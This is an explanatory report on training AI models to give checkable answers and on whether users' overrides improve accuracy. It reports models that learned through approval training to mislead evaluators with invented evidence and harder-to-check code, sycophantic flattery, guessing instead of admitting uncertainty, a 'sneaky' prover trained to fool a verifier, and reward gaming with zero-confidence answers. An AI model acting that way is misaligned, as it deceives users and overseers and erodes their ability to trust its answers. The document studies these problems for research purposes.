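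Their cases can't show how often complaints about chatbots succeed. To measure that, researchers would have to follow a representative sample of reports from the first complaint and then ask the system the same question again.

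## Training models to give answers people can check

How a model hedges, argues and concedes depends largely on its training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. They then adjust it by rewarding some answers over others, usually in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. In the other method, an answer scores one point if it matches an answer key and zero otherwise. Neither method directly rewards answers for being easy to check, and both can make them harder to check.

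### Rewarding what people approve of

Raters rarely have time to verify every claim, so they judge answers partly by appearance. Ibrahim and colleagues list a confident tone, citations and an orderly structure among the features that lead people to mistake a polished answer for a reliable one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval makes its wrong answers harder to catch. They used two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs, and had people judge output from before and after the training. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests.

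| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings of arguments about passages | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| The two easiest tests for each program | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the models were barely more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness even fell by 1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward.

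After training, the model argued better for its wrong answers. It had sometimes begun by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to catch. Its arguments were now more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs also became harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of those tests. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but was easier to fault.

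When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being right, the models answered correctly more often, and their remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. However, the models are old and small, and the programming reward only imitated how students test code. People with more time might also have caught more errors.

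*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with other measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers got the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

### How training amplifies agreement

Raters are also more likely to prefer an answer if it matches the user's beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites Sharma, Tong and colleagues, who found this pattern in comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training.

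Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small preference like this can grow. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how strongly the training pushes towards high rewards. When a user states a false belief, this gives

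odds of agreeing after = odds before × (average *e*^(*βr*) of agreeing answers ÷ average *e*^(*βr*) of correcting answers).

Suppose a model endorses a false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every correcting one. Training raises the rate to about 40% with *β* = 1 and about 65% with *β* = 2. If the model never endorsed the belief before training, the rate would stay at zero. Shapira and colleagues commonly found gaps in reward between agreeing and correcting answers in their experiments.

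They propose reducing the reward for agreeing by just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is one point in the example. A developer would have to know which beliefs are false, because a penalty on all agreement would also discourage the chatbot from accepting the homeowner's postmark.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which a user claimed to feel like both a "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Shapira and colleagues cite an account from OpenAI as evidence that the company had given too much weight to short-term signs of approval.

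### Why models guess

Grading answers against a key rewards guessing, though not flattery. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students in an exam where a blank and a wrong answer both earn nothing, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular language model tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

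"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper's theory predicts such errors even from models trained on perfectly accurate text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after learning to predict words. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but a test that gives points only for right answers discourages that.

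OpenAI's summary of the paper *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold, *t*, and scoring it as follows:

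- 1 point for a right answer
- 0 points for "I don't know"
- minus *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer.

If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying the expected score by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. It is therefore above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

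Suppose the chatbot has a 70% chance of being right about 15 May. At a threshold of 50%, a mistake loses 1 point, so answering earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses 3 points and answering loses 0.2 points on average, so the chatbot should say it doesn't know. At 90%, a mistake loses 9 points, while a threshold of zero gives the usual exam, in which guessing always raises the expected score.

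At the 50% threshold, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions, and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4. Both would have scored higher by declining every question.

### A test with stated penalties

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the paper, tests how scoring affects whether a simple safeguard is worth using. The model answers each question twice and declines to answer if the results disagree. The table shows points per 100 SimpleQA questions, first without the safeguard and then with it.

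| Model | Accuracy only | Model told that a mistake costs as much as a right answer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 14 → 17 |

The safeguard lowers every score in the first column and raises every score in the second, so a company that cares about its place on an accuracy leaderboard has a reason to leave it out. The models declined more often when the researchers told them that the penalty for mistakes would be larger, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when a mistake lost them 3 or 9 points.

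Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. A question about a film may be as short as one about a tax deadline, and the model has to infer which mistake would be more serious. The rule also has no category for a hedged answer. "Probably 15 May, but count from the postmark" is more useful to the homeowner than "I don't know", but training a model only on this rule would not encourage such answers.

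### Rewarding honest confidence

Another remedy has the model state its confidence with each answer and rewards it for both accuracy and calibration. In Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the reward is

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns only 0.19, but a wrong one loses just 0.01.

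If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out to

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero when *q* equals *p*, so the model scores best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with *p*, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 70% chance of being right scores an average of 0.49 if it states 70%, but 0.40 if it claims certainty.

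This reward can be derived from the threshold rule by scoring one answer at every threshold from 0 to 1 and weighting the score at each threshold *t* by 2(1 − *t*). The model answers only where its stated confidence *q* is above the threshold, so the weighted scores add up to 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which is the reward above. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove the general relationship between the two approaches in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

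Tan and colleagues also show that the balance between rewarding right answers and penalizing poor calibration matters. If the developer doubles the calibration penalty, the most a model can expect to earn from an honest attempt is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p*, its chance of being right, is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, which is more than the model can expect from an honest attempt on a hard question. When they trained a small model this way, its accuracy on the hardest questions in one set was 9.6%, compared with 20.3% under the original balance and 21.0% when they rewarded only right answers. On one set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy almost to zero. Models trained on badly designed rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

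### Results in 2025 and 2026

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs. When they rewarded only right answers, the model's accuracy was 63.0% and its calibration error was 0.37. When they added the confidence reward, the calibration error fell to 0.03 and accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1%. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the model trained with both rewards had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model rewarded only for right answers and 0.40 for the model before training.

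A later test was less favourable. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics with each reward. The first figure in each cell is for right answers only, and the second is with the confidence reward. (An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

| Model | Accuracy in mathematics | Calibration error on unfamiliar tasks | AUROC on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.50 → 0.20 | 0.50 → 0.54 |
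| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.55 → 0.66 |
| Llama-8B | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.53 → 0.28 | 0.52 → 0.64 |

Calibration improved greatly, but accuracy fell in all three models, by more than seven points in Llama-8B. On unfamiliar tasks, the first model's confidence still hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, so its calibration must have improved mainly because it stated lower confidence overall.

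Lee and Lee propose having the model also state its confidence in its reasoning, with a reward that penalises high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. This recovered some or most of the lost accuracy and improved calibration further. On unfamiliar tasks, however, AUROC rose only for Qwen3-8B, from 0.66 to 0.69.

Developers can also train how a model words its answers. Tao and colleagues trained a small model on examples of hedged language, which improved its calibration and its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. But these studies score the model's confidence against an answer key, so they don't show whether expressing that confidence would help people make better decisions.

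### Training against a listener

The wording of an answer affects whether people accept it, and developers can account for this in training. In *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), a speaker model generated several answers to a trivia question, and a listener model accepted or rejected each one based on how believable it sounded. Training then favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected.

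This scheme rewards hedging on wrong answers and penalizes it on right ones, so the speaker has to hedge selectively. In the medical search engine, by contrast, researchers placed the hedges at random. In a trial with people, participants accepted 47% fewer wrong answers after the training, with no drop in their acceptance of right ones. Tan and colleagues note that the method also led models to decline to answer more often when they were unsure.

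This is better evidence of a benefit to users than a lower calibration error, because people made the decisions. But the trained models signalled certainty partly through an authoritative tone and extra detail, which help a listener only when they accompany correct answers. Where the model is confident but wrong, these cues would make the mistake more persuasive, and the listener has no independent evidence to check it against.

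### Training against a checker

A prover-verifier game tries to make the reasoning itself easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), then at OpenAI, tested one in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using school mathematics problems with known answers. They had noticed that rewarding a strong model only for right answers could make its solutions harder for people to follow. The game works in rounds:

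1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a written solution is right.
2. A stronger model, the prover, practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns one for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and the next round begins.

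The sneaky role distinguishes this game from training on approval. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the reward stayed fixed while the model found ways to exploit it. In the game, the verifier is trained to catch each new trick, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that differ from convincing fakes.

The researchers then had people check solutions under time pressure. People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately when they came from later training rounds, even though only a small model had checked solutions during training. They judged the sneaky prover's later solutions less accurately, so the same training had made that prover better at deceiving people. The helpful prover also solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get answers right.

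A developer might accept that tradeoff for answers about medical doses but not for code that a computer will test anyway. The larger obstacle is finding suitable questions. A small verifier can check the arithmetic in a school problem, but it can't determine from the text alone whether a county allows 45 days or 30. The game also needs an answer key, which doesn't exist for many of the questions people ask chatbots.

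### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's, which it rewrote in January 2026, is a constitution for Claude. They ask for similar things:

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Say when an answer is uncertain, especially if the stakes are high | Convey neither more nor less confidence than the model has |
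| Pressure to agree | Don't flatter, and don't change the facts to suit how a user words the question | Be tactful without giving up honesty, and disagree when there is good reason |
| Users' own judgement | Don't steer users towards an agenda | Encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude |

The constitution goes further on the last point, since a model without an agenda could still leave its users dependent on it. Kalai and colleagues call OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty vague because it ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying by how much. Per hundred questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini gave two fewer right answers than o4-mini and 49 fewer wrong ones. The ranking alone isn't enough to determine whether that is a good trade, although most users would surely accept it.

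Models don't reliably meet these aims. When Tao and colleagues tested GPT-5, its ordinary wording didn't help readers spot its errors. In the picture tests of September 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned most of the correct answers that users disputed.

Such results don't show that the documents have no effect. To test that, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model trained with and without the documents, which outsiders can't do. Independent judgement is also harder to score than the other two aims. Researchers can count in an afternoon how many right answers a model abandons, but to find out whether Claude's users think more independently, they would need months of observation and a comparison group.

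### When a model learns to look checkable

Any of these rewards can fail as approval did, because a model learns to satisfy whatever the developer measures. Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for every assumption it states. The homeowner can find the mistake in "assuming the county mailed your notice on 31 March" but has nothing to look up in "assuming the usual rules apply". Both get the same reward, and the second is safer for the chatbot to write because nobody can show that it is wrong. A reward for citations has the same weakness if it doesn't test whether the cited page supports the claim.

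Developers may have trouble noticing when a model has learned to mislead people. Wen and colleagues point out that the same arguments can mislead developers who spot-check answers. The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at finding flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately sabotaged, but it did little better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead through ordinary training.

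A stronger test would use human checkers who played no part in the training. The company could give them right and wrong answers that the model produced before and after training, along with the evidence a real user would have, such as the county's notice, and measure how often they accept each kind and how long they take. The answers have become easier to check if people reject more of the wrong ones without rejecting more of the right ones or taking longer.

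## Whether users' corrections improve the result

Giving users more ways to disagree with an AI can make their decisions worse. On yes-or-no questions, an AI that is right more often than the user is also right in most cases where the two disagree. A user who overrides it more often may therefore get more answers wrong.

An override mends the result if the AI was wrong and the user's replacement is right, and it spoils the result if the AI was right. If both are wrong, nothing changes. This gives

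final accuracy = AI's accuracy + share of answers mended − share of answers spoiled,

so overriding helps only if users mend more answers than they spoil. On yes-or-no questions, more than half of the answers they override have to be wrong. When there are more options, the user also has to find the right replacement. Someone who manages that half the time needs more than two thirds of the overridden answers to be wrong.

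The more accurate the AI, the more selective users must be in overriding it if they are to improve the result. If it is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, they must override its wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they override its right ones. At 95% accuracy, the rate must be more than 19 times as high, and at 99%, more than 99 times. A user who is less accurate than the AI overall can still improve the result by overriding rarely and for good reasons, because only the overridden answers change.

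### An experiment with used cars

Participants failed this test in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment published in November 2026. The 240 participants, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings from a German website were reasonable or too high. For each listing, they saw the photographs, the specifications and advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

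The model had judged each car three times: from the photographs, from the specifications, and from both together. One group saw only the verdict based on both sources. The other groups also saw the two separate verdicts, an explanation, or both. The figures are shares of all decisions.

| What participants saw | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice overridden | Final decisions that were right |
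|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 24.2% | 10.9% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts added | 20.9% | 9.1% | 63.1% |
| Explanation added | 21.1% | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations added | 17.0% | 8.9% | 66.9% |

Across the four groups, people overrode the advice in 30.5% of decisions. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so about 32% of their overrides corrected an answer. That is slightly more than the 25% expected from overriding at random, but well below the 50% needed to break even. Someone who accepted all the advice would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any group was.

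The fullest display raised accuracy by five points (p = 0.011), but only because people overrode the AI less often. They accepted more of its right advice (77.4%, against 67.8% with the plain verdict) but caught fewer of its mistakes (35.4% against 43.8%). Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′, hardly differed between the plain verdict (about 0.31) and the fullest display (about 0.38).

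Showing the two separate verdicts changed participants' decisions mainly when the verdicts agreed. On those listings, it raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Participants seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and the researchers had fixed its accuracy at 75% whether or not the verdicts agreed. The participants' assumption was understandable, since agreement may well go with accuracy in an ordinary product. But they got no feedback on their decisions, so they couldn't learn that the assumption was wrong here.

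The experiment had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether the advice helped people compared with working alone. Participants earned a fixed fee however well they did, and a buyer with several thousand euros at stake might have looked harder. Participants also couldn't inspect the car or ask the seller anything, so they had little information that the AI hadn't already used.

### People and AI compared across many experiments

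The same problem appears in larger bodies of evidence. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people made about 14 in every 100 answers worse by rejecting AI advice, and improved at most about 10.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results on different scales, it used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

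The average conceals a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from a single study, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, illustrate this:

| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
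| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The AI got 27 of every hundred bird answers wrong. By the formula above, people corrected at least 17 more answers per hundred than they made wrong. On the hotel reviews, they made four more answers per hundred wrong than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. These figures are consistent with that explanation.

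These experiments mostly predate today's chatbots, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find, read and code experiments on generative AI, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but fell short of the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less certain because it rests on the 171 results for which researchers had also tested the AI alone. The three researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so they could have missed errors by the agents.

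In the newer analysis, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. As in the car experiment, they may just have accepted more answers from an AI that was better at the task. Results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, whether compared with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. Studies that divided tasks this way may differ from the others in other respects, so this result is more a lead for experiments than a finding about causes.

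### Doctors and diagnosis

Some of the widest gaps between AI and people are now in medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system that works through a case step by step, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was 83% accurate on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The tests it chose also cost less than the doctors', according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

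The doctors were generalists. A Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), cites TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. The comparison with emergency cases is fairer in this respect, and the AI still did much better.

The study compared doctors with the AI, though, and didn't test doctors correcting the AI. The override condition shows roughly how selective they would need to be. Suppose that when the system is wrong on a hard case and a generalist rejects its diagnosis, the generalist finds the right one 36% of the time. Overriding would then improve accuracy only if more than about 74% of the rejected diagnoses were wrong, while only 17% of all the system's diagnoses are wrong. A doctor who has noticed a rash that nobody mentioned to the system might be that selective, but one acting on a general feeling of doubt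 is unlikely to be. Doctors can also respond to doubt by ordering another test, and an experiment that scored only the final choice between two diagnoses would miss this.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion but don't fill this gap. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1, by then an old model, outperformed physicians on a range of tasks that included real emergency cases. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes more mixed results from *JAMA Network Open*, where models were good at the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. If that weakness persists in newer models, asking a doctor "What else could this be?" may be more useful than asking whether the model's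 answer looks right.

### Reasons to let people override anyway

Average accuracy matters much less when the user knows something the AI doesn't, such as the date on the homeowner's postmark. Nearly every override based on such a fact will correct an answer. The experiments provide little evidence about these cases because they usually give the person and the AI the same information. The 2024 meta-analysis also included only studies that scored the AI working alone, which leaves out tasks that an AI can't do without a fact from the user.

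Freiesleben and colleagues' proof about extra evidence supports using such facts, but it favours giving them to the AI over simply rejecting its answer, which would leave the homeowner without a date.

Another reply is that averages count all mistakes equally, although a few may be disastrous. In the car experiment, people made 20.8 right answers wrong for every 9.7 wrong answers they corrected, so their overrides would have been worthwhile if each mistake they corrected had been more than about 2.1 times as harmful as each one they introduced. A wrong drug dose could easily meet that standard, since an overdose can kill and a needless call to a pharmacist wastes a few minutes.

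Users' corrections help only if users catch the grave errors, and the evidence on that is discouraging. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. More experienced radiologists were affected less, but they were still affected. *Confirmation bias* cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI did no better on three tasks than the AI alone, even on cases unlike those the AI had learned from, where people might be expected to contribute most.

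Rare, serious errors are therefore a better reason to pause than to override the AI's answer. A patient surprised by a dose can wait before taking it and ask a pharmacist. If the AI was right, the patient has lost a little time but still has the right answer.

People may also lose the ability to check answers if they seldom use it. An AI that is wrong once in a hundred answers gives its users little practice at spotting mistakes, and users who have lost the skill will find the override condition even harder to meet. The nearest evidence is a 2022 experiment, also cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, in which recruiters assessed résumés with help from an AI. Those given a better AI read less carefully and did worse than those given one that the researchers had deliberately made imperfect. This shows that people put in less effort when they have a good assistant, but not that they lose the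 ability to check its work.

To measure lost skill, researchers would have to follow people for months and then test them without AI. Participants in the car experiment typically finished in 17 minutes, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 estimates don't establish what happens to learning or skill retention. Even if skill fades, that wouldn't necessarily mean people should override the AI more in real cases. A hospital could have radiologists read some scans before they see the AI's opinion, or practise on old scans with known diagnoses. Either option would take up their time without exposing patients to extra mistakes.

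### A claim to decide, or to be heard

Some people would defend the right to override an AI's answer even if it made decisions less accurate. This right is easiest to defend when the person deciding bears the consequences. A chatbot may be right that an appeal would probably save the homeowner $200, but the homeowner isn't mistaken to prefer not to argue with the county. Even on a factual matter, such as whether a car is overpriced, many people would say that buyers are entitled to make mistakes with their own money.

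The car experiment gives a rough idea of how much accuracy can be lost when users override the AI. Its participants, who were free to override, got between 8 and 13 fewer decisions right in every hundred than if they had accepted everything. Someone who values independence may accept that loss, particularly for small decisions, but it would be hard to defend for drug doses.

The argument is much weaker for a loan officer, because the applicant bears the consequences when the officer overrules a program. The applicant, however, has a claim to be heard. The European right to contest automated decisions doesn't depend on proof that appeals improve accuracy, and Yurrita and colleagues' interviewees generally wanted a human reviewer. Hearing objections mainly takes up the reviewer's time. It needn't reduce accuracy much, because the reviewer can read every objection and reverse only the decisions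 that the evidence shows to be wrong.

### Where human checking adds accuracy

Any experiment that reports how often people override right and wrong answers can be turned into a break-even point, the AI accuracy above which their overrides do more harm than good. On yes-or-no questions it is

wrong answers overridden ÷ (wrong answers overridden + right answers overridden),

with both given as rates. The table applies this to the car experiment and to two fact-checking experiments described earlier, by Warren and colleagues and by Si and colleagues.

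| Task and help given | Wrong answers overridden | Right answers overridden | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car prices, overall verdict only | 44% | 32% | 58% |
| Car prices, fullest display | 35% | 23% | 61% |
| Claims, with two evidence documents (Warren) | 64% | 27% | 71% |
| Claims, with an AI explanation (Si) | 35% | 13% | 73% |
| Claims, with an explanation and Wikipedia passages (Si) | 43% | 13% | 77% |

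The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, people would probably accept more from an AI they knew to be better, and Warren and colleagues' participants didn't have to supply the right verdict when they rejected one. Still, the three highest figures come from tasks where people judged factual claims, and the highest comes from a group that had outside evidence as well as an explanation. In Si and colleagues' experiment, adding the passages helped people catch more mistakes without rejecting more right answers, but the break-even point was still just below the AI's actual accuracy of 78%.

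Expertise can do more, as the bird pictures suggest. Those participants were already better than the AI, and they raised its accuracy from 73% to 90%. It is less clear how often this happens with professionals, because most of the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. As models overtake experts on more tasks, fewer people will be better than the AI to begin with.

Corrections are most likely to help on tasks where an answer is much easier to verify than to produce. Among the earlier tasks Fok and Weld list, people and AI together consistently beat either alone only where people could verify the answer. Verification helps users reject wrong answers while keeping right ones, which general suspicion can't do. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a user who overrides 57% of its wrong answers lowers overall accuracy if they also override more than 3% of its right ones. Nobody in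 the table came close to overriding so few. But a homeowner who calls the county, and changes the date only if the county gives a different one, will almost never replace a right answer.
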